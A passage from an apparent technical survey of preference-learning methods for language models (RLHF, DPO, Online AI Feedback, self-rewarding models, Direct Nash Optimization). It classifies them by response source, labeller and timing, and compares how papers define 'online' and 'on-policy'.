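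Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as clearly better than those trained on the earlier, static dataset. The new responses also added examples at the top of the quality range, where the reward model previously had few. The improvement could have come just from having more data, so Bai and colleagues ran another comparison with the dataset size held fixed, which supported their conclusion.

They also measured how long a fixed reward model stays reliable. They split the static dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored its responses with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. The test can only understate the problem, because both halves came from the same sources and the test misses any mistake the two models share.

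Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2, its open-weight chat model of 2023. Annotators labelled new batches about once a week. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of responses from the latest version of the model, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar responses. In both projects, people labelled responses between rounds, and the reward model still scored responses within a round that nobody had judged.

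Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of people. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected labels for 1,000 prompts, retrained the reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

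With the reward model from the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, while the reward model's score stayed higher. By the fourth round this collapse no longer occurred, even when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 prompts and the policy restarted from the SFT model. That version had no more labels than the first round, so the newer responses must account for much of the improvement. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better.

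Retraining didn't remove the problem, however. Gains shrank after three rounds, and the policy could still exploit the reward model slightly after four. A policy that had already gone wrong was hard to correct. Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable choice, whereas continuing from the latest policy often preserved its faults. The models were tiny by current standards, and a gold reward model is more consistent than a group of people.

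The main obstacle is the time and money that human labels require. Guo and colleagues report that a visible change in a model's behaviour took about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples. At one minute per sample, labelling them would take a person roughly 4,300 hours, and training would have to wait for the labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

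### Asking the judge directly

Replacing people with a language-model judge makes it practical to label responses at every training step. Many RLAIF systems still use the judge only once, to label a dataset, and then fit a fixed reward model to those labels. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale" once the policy's responses have drifted away from those in the dataset.

They compared this arrangement with direct-RLAIF, in which the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The judge was the Extra-Small PaLM 2 in both versions, and the policy and reward model were the same size. Human raters preferred the direct version's summaries 60% of the time.

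Here the AI judge stayed the same and only the way its judgements were used to train the policy changed, but the result has at least three possible explanations. The reward model may have become stale, or it may have copied the judge imperfectly from the start. The direct version also used ratings, while the reward model learned from comparisons, and He and colleagues' results suggest that ratings can be more accurate.

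Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to direct methods. Their Online AI Feedback algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A language-model judge compares them, in both orders, and the average decides which is the winner and which the loser.
3. The loss of a direct method, such as DPO, IPO or SLiC, updates the policy on that pair.

The policy's weights affect both the loss and which responses appear in step 1. The algorithm leaves the second effect out of the gradient, treating the pair as if it had come from a fixed dataset, so the update in step 3 is the same as in ordinary DPO.

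In the main experiments the policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was PaLM 2 Large. The prompts came from three preference datasets: TL;DR, Anthropic Helpfulness and Anthropic Harmlessness. Offline DPO trained on the responses and human labels already in those datasets. Human raters then compared the best online model with the best offline one and scored their responses from 1 to 5:

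| Task | Online DPO wins | Ties | Online DPO loses | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The other two losses gave similar results on TL;DR. Online IPO won 64.81% of comparisons with offline IPO and lost 3.71%, and online SLiC won 71.43% and lost 1.59%. In a four-way comparison, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties.

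Online DPO also produced longer responses, which raters often favour. When Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, online DPO still scored highest. In later work, He and colleagues ran DPO on the same three datasets with newer models. When they switched from offline to online DPO, the policy's win rate against the reference responses, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, rose from 67% to 78% on TL;DR and from 81% to 90% on Helpfulness. But the average Helpfulness response also grew from 275 to 654 characters, so length remains a concern.

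### What Online AI Feedback changed

The human raters' verdict is clear, but offline and online DPO differed in more than one respect:

| Run | Response source | Labeller | Time of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Other policies | People | Before training |
| Online DPO | Current policy | PaLM 2 Large | At each step |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Current policy | Fixed reward model fitted to PaLM 2 Large's labels | At each step |
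| RLAIF | Current policy | The same fixed reward model | At each step |

Offline DPO and the main version of online DPO differ in the response source, the labeller, the time of labelling and the amount of data. At 128 pairs per step, an online run of 12,000 steps uses about 1.5 million new pairs, while an offline run reuses the same dataset. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model began to fall sharply after about 3,500 steps, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

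Their experiments with smaller judges hold the response source and the time of labelling fixed. The table shows how often online DPO won on TL;DR according to Gemini Pro, another Google model, next to the judges' agreement with people in Lee and colleagues' tests:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Wins against SFT model | Wins against offline DPO | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
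| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With the two smaller judges, online DPO usually lost to offline DPO trained on human labels. Fresh responses and a label at every step were not enough to produce the main result, which also needed a strong judge. Fresh responses may still have helped in every run, with the smaller judges' mistakes cancelling the benefit. Human raters saw a smaller difference than Gemini Pro did, giving the run with the smallest judge an average of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

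The pattern also depends on the task and the policy. On the Helpfulness task, with PaLM 2 Small as the policy, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time even with the Extra-Small judge, and 89.3% of the time with the Large judge.

A more direct test would be to relabel the old pairs with PaLM 2 Large and then train a model on them with offline DPO. Comparing this run with ordinary offline DPO would isolate the effect of the labeller, while comparing it with online DPO would show the joint effect of new responses and labels for them. Guo and colleagues don't report such a run.

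One experiment used RLAIF's reward model as the labeller for online DPO. This version of online DPO beat RLAIF. Both methods had the same labeller and learned from their own current responses, so the result mainly reflects the difference in learning algorithm. However, it won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with PaLM 2 Large as the labeller, again according to Gemini Pro.

Guo and colleagues read the second result as evidence that a fixed reward model generalises poorly as the policy changes. That is plausible, but the labellers probably also differed in size. Guo and colleagues followed the training procedures of Lee and colleagues, who built all their reward models from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. A small reward model trained to imitate a large judge would make extra mistakes even on the responses it learned from. When Lee and colleagues compared a judge and a reward model of the same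 size, the direct judge had a smaller advantage, 60% to 40%. The two figures come from different algorithms and different evaluators, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of size.

The feedback for both online DPO and RLAIF originated with PaLM 2 Large, but online DPO received that model's judgements directly, while RLAIF received a reward model's extrapolation from them. The reward-model run's result of under 30% shows how much this difference can matter. It also bears on the claim, in Guo and colleagues' conclusion, that the two methods received AI feedback of the same quality and differed only in the learning procedure.

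A practical advantage of a direct judge is that developers can change what it rewards by editing its instructions, without a new dataset or reward model. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to favour short or very short answers, the average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the SFT model's 3.19.

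### When the judge is stronger than the demonstrations

If a strong judge accounts for much of the gain, a developer might do as well by having the strong model write responses for the policy to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility. Many open models of the time first imitated responses from GPT-3.5 and then learned from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. An improvement in the second stage could come from learning from comparisons or simply from training on GPT-4's output for the first time.

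The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For AI feedback, the base model was first fine-tuned to imitate GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 compared a response from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, and DPO then trained the model on these comparisons. In the alternative method, the base model was only fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's answers to 805 test instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model.

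AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most base models compared with imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for all of them, even though the test used the same judge that had supplied the feedback. When the first stage also used GPT-4's responses, AI feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

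In these experiments, most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a stronger model to judge responses than to write the demonstrations. The setup in Online AI Feedback was similar in that the judge, PaLM 2 Large, was much larger than the policy and had not written the policy's training examples. Guo and colleagues' comparisons don't include a policy trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries.

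A stronger judge isn't always necessary, however. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, yet human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognise some better answers that it doesn't reliably write.

Sharma and colleagues use a simulation with 100 possible responses to suggest why feedback has limits. A strong teacher mostly produces responses around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student produces them around the 40th. Training the student on half a million labelled pairs of its own responses improves it, but it still does worse than a model that imitates the teacher, because the student's pairs contain almost none of the best responses.

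They also trained each of two models on preferences over the other's responses. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% with its own responses and 68.5% with those of Llama 7B, a weaker model. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral scored much higher than Llama with either source, but changing the source made no clear difference, since each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the pairs were built by the paper's usual method, however, GPT-3.5 wrote one response in every pair, and only the other response was exchanged.

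Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise an excellent answer than to write one, so human comparisons may contain information that human demonstrations lack.

### A cheap labeller with occasional expert feedback

Developers can use more than one labeller in a training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) combine a cheap labeller that scores every response with an expensive expert who judges only a few. The method is meant for tasks that can't be checked automatically, where qualified people can judge the work but not at the volume that training requires.

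A language model played the expert in their experiments. In one, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment research experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The cheap labeller, or proxy, was a model of the same kind as the policy. The most successful version worked as follows:

1. The expert writes a critique and a score for several thousand responses from the starting policy, and the proxy learns to reproduce them.
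2. The policy trains for a few hundred steps on the proxy's scores.
3. The latest policy writes new responses, the expert judges a sample of them, and the proxy trains on the new critiques.
4. Policy training continues with the updated proxy, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement that the policy achieved when the expert scored every response. An untrained proxy with only the expert's instructions recovered 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for research plans before further training made the work worse. With regular updates from the expert, the policy recovered about 80% for stories using as few as a twentieth of the expert judgements, and all of it using a third. For research plans, it recovered the full improvement using a tenth of the judgements.

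The updates counteracted the reward model's distribution shift. The researchers found that the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores on the current policy's responses fell as the policy trained and rose again after each round of new judgements.

The content of the judgements mattered as well as their timing. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores, without the critiques, also regained its accuracy after each update. But within 200 steps the policy had learned to exploit the proxy again, even when it received as many expert judgements as in the most heavily supervised run.

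Updating the proxy's instructions without changing its weights was less effective. The researchers gave it new scoring guidelines or worked examples based on the expert's latest critiques. For stories, this recovered at most 35% of the improvement, using about one-fiftieth as many expert judgements. Nearly all the benefit of new guidelines came in the first round. For research plans, repeated revisions did no better than the proxy's original instructions.

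These results cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Human experts may also be less consistent than a single language model. In this arrangement, the proxy labels responses at each step and the expert labels responses between rounds, so new responses come with every update but new expert judgements come only every several hundred updates.

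## The main methods placed by response source and labeller

Most well-known methods use one of a few combinations of response source, labeller and time of labelling. The table covers the responses used to update the policy. If a method has a separate reward model, that model was trained on another set of responses, often from a different source.

Some methods work in rounds. In each round, a copy of the policy generates a large set of responses, and training uses the whole set before the next round begins. "Latest copy" means the copy that generated the set. "One batch" means the much shorter interval between samplings in reinforcement learning.

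| Method | Response source | Labeller | Time of labelling | Refresh interval | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO as first outlined | Reference policy | People | Before training | Never | DPO |
| DPO on a public dataset | Other policies | People or a language-model judge | Before training | Never | DPO |
| SLiC, direct | Other policies | People | Before training | Never | Hinge plus imitation |
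| SLiC, sample and rank | Reference policy | Fixed reward or ranking model | Before training | Never | Hinge plus imitation |
| RSO | Reference policy, filtered | Fixed ranking model | Before training | Never | DPO or hinge |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Current policy | Fixed reward model | At each step | One batch | Policy gradient |
| PPO with repeated human labelling | Current policy | Reward model retrained on new human labels | At each step, with people between rounds | One batch | Policy gradient |
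| Llama 2's rejection sampling | Latest copy, later also older ones | Reward model retrained on new human labels | Between rounds | One round | Imitation of the best response |
| Iterative DPO | Latest copy | Fixed reward model or people | Between rounds | One round | DPO |
| Self-rewarding models | Latest copy | Latest copy | Between rounds | One round | DPO |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Latest copy and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Between rounds | One round | Similar to DPO |
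| Online AI Feedback | Current policy | Language-model judge | At each step | One update | DPO, IPO or SLiC |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Current policy | Program | At each step | One batch | Policy gradient |

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the policy generated 512 responses at a time. PPO split each batch into eight groups of 64 and made one update on each group, so the policy generated new responses after every eight updates. The full run of 256,000 responses took 500 batches and 4,000 updates. In the first round of self-rewarding training, by contrast, a single pass over the data takes about 250 updates without any new responses.

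DPO has two rows because its paper describes two practices, sampling from the reference policy and reusing public datasets. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that DPO's experiments on human preference data used responses from other policies. The paper's method, RSO, instead filters the SFT model's responses and labels them with a ranking model.

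### An easy placement: SLiC

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes two named forms of the method. Both start from a model trained by imitation to summarise Reddit posts.

The direct form trains this model on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from an earlier project. Several other models wrote the summaries, so the responses come from other policies and the labels come from people.

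In the sample-and-rank form, the SFT model generates eight new summaries of each post. A ranking model, trained on the same human comparisons, then compares them in a knockout tournament. Finding a winner takes seven comparisons, each of which provides a training pair. The response source is now the reference policy, and the labeller is a fixed model. The policy's weights don't affect the sampling or ranking once training begins, so both forms label before training and never refresh the data.

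Moving from one form to the other changes both the response source and the labeller, so comparing their results can't show which change mattered.

### PPO with one or more rounds of human labels

PPO with a fixed reward model is nearly as easy to place, but the reward model's training data needs a separate description. Most of the responses that people compared for InstructGPT came from supervised policies, and some came from PPO policies. According to the InstructGPT paper, developers can repeat the cycle, with people comparing responses from the best policy so far.

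In their weekly rounds, Bai and colleagues mixed the new comparisons with the old ones. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, which would also narrow the next set of comparisons, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different points in training and different rounds.

Ye and Benton's method belongs in the same row, with an expert language model in place of the people.

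### DPO in rounds

Iterative DPO repeats DPO with new responses. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, use a typical version:

1. The latest copy of the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a new set.
2. A labeller judges selected pairs of these responses.
3. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs, and the result writes the responses for the next round.

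The experiments started from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one ordinary run of DPO on existing data. Unlike in BPO, the SFT model remained the anchor in every round. A small ranking model provided the labels in place of the human labellers the method is designed for.

Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs, and this work compared ways of choosing which one to send to the labeller. It ranked the pairs by the gap in the policy's implicit reward between the two responses. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest gaps worked worst. A small gap means the policy hardly distinguishes between the two responses. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the labeller on 55% of the smallest-gap pairs and 63% of the largest-gap pairs, so labels on the smallest-gap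 pairs corrected the policy more often. Two runs with the same response source, labeller, refresh interval and number of labels can therefore learn different things.

Versions of iterative DPO also differ in what they do with old pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing the method with open models, adds each round's pairs to a pool and trains on the whole pool. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also allows the pool to start with an existing dataset. The pool then contains responses from other policies and from several earlier copies of the model, although only the latest copy generates new responses.

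### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained is also the labeller and judges its own responses. Earlier work on iterative DPO had used a fixed reward model as the labeller.

The starting model was Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. Another fine-tuned model had written these evaluations, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then worked as follows:

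1. A separate model, which stayed fixed, wrote new prompts.
2. The latest copy of the policy wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same copy scored every response out of 5, three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal, and DPO trained the next version on these pairs.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model after one round beat the starting model on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. After two rounds, it beat the one-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The model's scores also agreed better with human rankings than before, so the labeller improved along with the policy. The training did not improve the model's mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this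 weakness by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

No person labels anything during the rounds, but human preferences still have an influence through the evaluation examples. Not every method in which the policy labels its own responses has this human influence. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, a response's reward is its log-probability under the latest copy, which also serves as the anchor. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy for this reward has probabilities proportional to their squares, which are about 0.11, 0.24 and 0.66. C gains probability because it was already the most likely response, whether or not anyone would prefer it. Describing the labeller as "the policy itself" is therefore incomplete without an explanation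 of how the policy produces the label.

### A hard placement: Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, want to learn from preferences that no set of fixed scores can represent, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They give each response a score that depends on its competition:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

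This is the probability that $y$ beats a response from the latest copy of the policy, $\pi_t$. Suppose that copy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the preferences form the cycle above, and two identical responses each win half the time. The scores are then 0.40 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C, so training favours B. If the probabilities move to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 while the preferences stay the same, A's score rises to 0.85 because A beats B, which is now the most common response.

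The theoretical goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each response a probability of one third.

With a fixed reward, the response source doesn't affect the training target. In Direct Nash Optimization, the reward's definition includes the policy's own distribution, so the target changes each round.

The practical version is also difficult to place. In every round, the latest copy of the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 writes one. GPT-4 then judges the responses, and training uses only pairs with a large difference in quality. The policy writes most of the training data, but the table lists GPT-4 in both columns because it is a much stronger writer and judges its own work in some pairs.

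In the main result, a 7-billion-parameter model raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is also the evaluator. We can't tell from this score how much of the gain came from repeated rounds and how much from GPT-4's answers. The distinction matters because, in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, imitating GPT-4 often worked as well as learning from its preferences.

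### A recipe that covers several rows

Published training recipes often combine methods. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling. It sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest model, selected one using the best reward model available at the time, and trained the policy to imitate it. Afterwards, Meta also ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling before sampling again, so the final model belongs in two rows.

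Meta sampled these answers only from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on them too. The responses came from the largest model's own latest copy, but for the smaller models they came from another policy. One dataset can therefore have two places in the table within a single project.

For each early version, Meta used only answers from the one before it. The third version then became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poetry. Meta began to include the best answers from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. Older responses can apparently preserve abilities that training on only the newest ones might lose.

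### Rare and impossible combinations

No row in the table combines new labels with old responses. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes this combination as feasible but rare. For example, a developer could keep a fixed set of responses and ask the labeller about them as training goes on.

There is usually little reason to do so. If a judge's preferences stay the same, an answer collected during training is worth no more than one collected in advance, and labelling in advance is simpler. Waiting can help in three situations:

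- The labeller improves. A self-rewarding model could score its earlier responses again after each round, and Meta could have used its newest reward model to rescore answers from older versions.
- The developer can afford only some labels. The current policy's implicit rewards could show which of the old pairs are worth sending to the labeller.
- The score depends on the current policy, as in Direct Nash Optimization, where A's score rose from 0.40 to 0.85.

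People could also judge the current policy's responses at every step, and only the cost of so many labels stands in the way.

People generally can't label the policy's responses before training, because the policy hasn't written them yet. Very short answers can be an exception. If a prompt has only three possible responses, there are three possible pairs, so people could label them all in advance. Open-ended text has too many possible responses for this.

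The policy could judge responses from other models, a combination that is unused but would be easy to try. Self-rewarding models already judge responses under written instructions, and the procedure does not require the responses to be their own.

### Methods with the same source, labeller and time

The response source, the labeller and the time of labelling determine whose judgements can influence the policy and which responses those judgements cover, but not what the policy learns from them.

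Direct SLiC and DPO on a public dataset can use exactly the same pairs, but their losses are different. SLiC's loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

The first part, the hinge, is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by the margin $\delta$. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the policy close to the SFT model by training it to imitate a target response. Unlike DPO, SLiC doesn't compare the policy's probabilities with those of a reference policy.

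Suppose the SFT model already gives the winner a probability of 0.8 and the loser 0.2, a difference in log-probability of about 1.39. With $\delta = 1$, the value in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the hinge loss is zero from the start, so the preference has no effect. DPO still pushes the winner's probability up on the same pair, because it measures change from the reference policy and its implicit rewards therefore start out equal.

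The form of the labeller can matter too. Zhao and colleagues tried two labellers for sample-and-rank SLiC, both trained on the same human comparisons. One scored each summary separately, and the other compared two summaries directly. The comparing labeller agreed with people slightly more often on new pairs, 73.2% against 71.3%. Human raters then compared each resulting policy with a larger model that OpenAI had trained with PPO. The policy trained with the comparing labeller won 66% of the time, and the one trained with the scoring labeller won 56%. Both labellers are fixed models, so they share a cell in the table.

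Two runs that both use PPO against a reward model can also differ in their prompts. InstructGPT's PPO stage used only prompts from users of OpenAI's models, while Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their own dataset and 369,000 written by a language model. Bai and colleagues found that the policy learned about equally fast from their two kinds of prompt, but this may not hold for other sets of prompts.

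Finally, PPO runs differ in how many times they train on each response. InstructGPT had a refresh interval of eight updates but used each response in only one of them. Another run might make several passes over the same batch. The refresh interval limits how old a response can become, while the number of passes affects how much the policy can overfit to it.

### Other ways to classify the methods

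Gao and colleagues divide preference learning into four components: the model, the data, the feedback and the algorithm. They class algorithms by whether each update needs one response, a pair or a longer list. A further class changes the prompt or the output without training. The scheme usefully separates the algorithm from the origin of the data, so it can describe DPO with either stored pairs or new ones.

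Its categories for data are less precise. Gao and colleagues put responses from the current policy in one category and all other responses in another, which groups data from the starting model with data from an unrelated model. Their outline of the training procedure also has only two branches. In one, the policy generates responses and gets feedback on them immediately; in the other, both the responses and the feedback are already stored. New labels on old responses fit neither branch, although Gao and colleagues mention this possibility.

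In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) ask whether a method samples new responses from the policy, whether it makes more than one update on each of them, and whether its loss lowers the probability of some responses, which they call a negative gradient.

Methods with the same response source and labeller can still differ on the last question. Llama 2's rejection sampling only imitates the best response, whereas DPO in rounds also makes the worse one less likely, which is called a negative gradient. Reinforcement learning has a negative gradient as well. For example, if two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, their average is 1.25, and an update that measures scores from the average makes the first response more likely and the second less likely.

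The scheme leaves out the labeller because Tajwar and colleagues study how different methods learn from the same underlying reward. It therefore puts PPO with a fixed reward model in the same category as PPO with new human labels every week. Their table also marks PPO as reusing its samples, which the algorithm permits, although InstructGPT's run didn't reuse any by their definition.

Raheja and Pochhi's January 2026 survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sorts methods along three axes: the model of how preferences arise, the way the method limits departures from the reference policy, and whether the data is online or offline. The first two axes describe the loss in much more detail than the other schemes do. For example, they distinguish methods that assume the Bradley-Terry model from those that look for a Nash equilibrium, and methods with a reference policy from those without one.

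Raheja and Pochhi call their axes independent, but their table assigns each method a single data setting. It lists DPO as offline and PPO as online, even though the text later describes DPO with new data in each round. The table also lists the Bradley-Terry model as a property of GRPO, but when GRPO learns from automatic checks, a program marks each answer and no preference model is involved.

Their general formula has a similar problem with SLiC. Like DPO, it uses the change from the reference policy, while Zhao and colleagues' hinge uses only the policy's probabilities. For the pair with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the general formula gives a loss of 1 at the start of training and the original hinge gives 0. Liu and colleagues treat the two versions as separate losses.

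The differences between the schemes are easiest to see by asking which pairs of methods each can tell apart:

| Pair of methods | Source, labeller and time | Gao and colleagues | Tajwar and colleagues | Raheja and Pochhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the reference policy's responses; DPO on another model's | Yes | No | No | No |
| PPO with a fixed reward model; PPO with new human labels each week | Yes | No | No | No |
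| Iterative DPO with a reward model; self-rewarding models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DPO and direct SLiC on the same pairs | No | No | No | Yes |

The three facts in the second column are the most useful for working out which judgements reached the policy. Predicting how training will go also requires knowing the loss, the source of the prompts, the rule for selecting pairs and the number of times each response is used.

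## What online, offline, on-policy and iterative mean in different papers

Most papers call PPO with a fixed reward model online and a few call it offline, although they agree about how it works. They disagree about whether "online" refers to the response, the judgement of that response, or both. When a robot arm makes a new movement, the real world also returns a new result, so one word can cover both the behaviour and the feedback. A language model, however, can write a new response and get its score from a reward model trained on old labels.

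### Four definitions of online

In an appendix on terminology, Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy generates both responses and a preference function labels them during training. That function can be people, a reward model or a language model. Training is offline if the responses and their labels exist beforehand and stay fixed.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues, in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, define online learning only by whether the learner can query the "preference oracle", the original judge, during training. An offline learner has only a dataset of past choices. The definition doesn't specify who writes the responses, but the online learner's main advantage is that it can choose them well. The theoretical algorithm compares responses from its best policy so far with responses from a second policy, chosen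 to make the comparison informative.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use "online" and "offline" to describe where responses come from. They compare two versions of IPO with the same loss. The online version samples responses from the current policy, and the offline version takes them from a fixed dataset. The online version gets its labels from a preference model trained on the same human choices that the offline version uses, so it receives no new human judgements. They point out that an online learner in ordinary reinforcement learning observes the true reward, so they didn't assume that online training would keep its usual advantage here.

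Gao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that preference learning has no unified definition of "online" and "offline". They call learning online if feedback arrives in real time and offline if it comes from storage. The feedback can come from the judge or from an approximation of the judge, such as a reward model. They also say that new labels can feasibly be collected for old responses, which implies that online training doesn't have to use the current policy's responses.

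Applying the four definitions to the possible combinations of responses and labels shows where they conflict:

| Responses | Labels | Guo and colleagues | Ye, Xiong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | Offline | Offline | Offline | Offline |
| Stored | New, from the original judge | Neither | Online | Offline | Online |
| From the current policy | New, from a fixed reward model | Online | Offline | Online | Online |
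| From the current policy | New, from the original judge | Online | Online | Online | Online |

The definitions agree when the responses and the labels are both old or both new, but disagree when only one is new. New labels on stored responses are rare in practice, so disagreement about that case matters little. The other case matters more because standard RLHF uses a fixed reward model to score responses from the current policy.

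### Two definitions of on-policy

Guo and colleagues call training on-policy if the current policy wrote both responses in the pair, and off-policy otherwise. Samples from the starting model are therefore on-policy only for the first update, which changes the policy. Gao and colleagues make the same point.

Few researchers apply this definition literally. Only 500 of the 4,000 updates in InstructGPT's PPO run used responses from the current weights, yet Guo and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF as on-policy. They also classify iterative DPO as on-policy, although it can train for a whole round on responses from one copy of the policy. There is no agreed limit on how old the weights that generate the responses can be before a method stops counting as on-policy.

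In their 2026 P²-DPO paper, Zhang and colleagues adopt Yang and colleagues' threshold definition, which counts any response with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$ as on-policy, whatever its source. A response's label also stays the same throughout training, because the reference policy never changes. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the current policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.15, an A from an unrelated model is on-policy, and a C just sampled from the current policy is off-policy. The strict definition classifies both the opposite way.

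The threshold suits Zhang and colleagues' concern that DPO learns little from very improbable responses, but they could describe the responses that meet it as "likely under the reference policy" instead of using a word that usually refers to where responses come from.

The same paper also uses the word in its usual sense when it calls its own pairs on-policy by definition. It calls data that relies on external feedback inherently off-policy. In the work it criticises, a person or a stronger model often rewrites a response, which changes the response's source. But an outside judge can also choose between two of the policy's own responses, as in Online AI Feedback, whose pairs are on-policy even by the strict definition.

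### A contradiction in the Online AI Feedback paper

Guo and colleagues call a pair on-policy if the current policy generated its responses, and online if the feedback was also given during training. Every online pair is therefore also on-policy. They note, however, that online training can technically be off-policy, for instance if it combines online and offline data, although this is rarely done.

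Suppose half the pairs in each batch are new and half come from an old dataset. The new pairs are online and on-policy, and the old pairs are offline and off-policy, so no single pair is both online and off-policy. The remark can be true of the whole run only if a run counts as online when some of its feedback is new and as off-policy when some of its responses are old. The definitions don't include such a rule, because they describe one batch at a time and assume all its pairs have the same origin.

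The main text suggests a simpler solution, in which "online" describes only the feedback, as it does for Gao and colleagues. Guo and colleagues call their algorithm on-policy because it samples from the current policy, and online because it uses a language-model judge. Their table of methods also has separate columns for on-policy generation and online feedback. Under this definition, new labels on old responses would be online and off-policy without contradiction. The table doesn't show the difference because each method in it has either both properties or neither.

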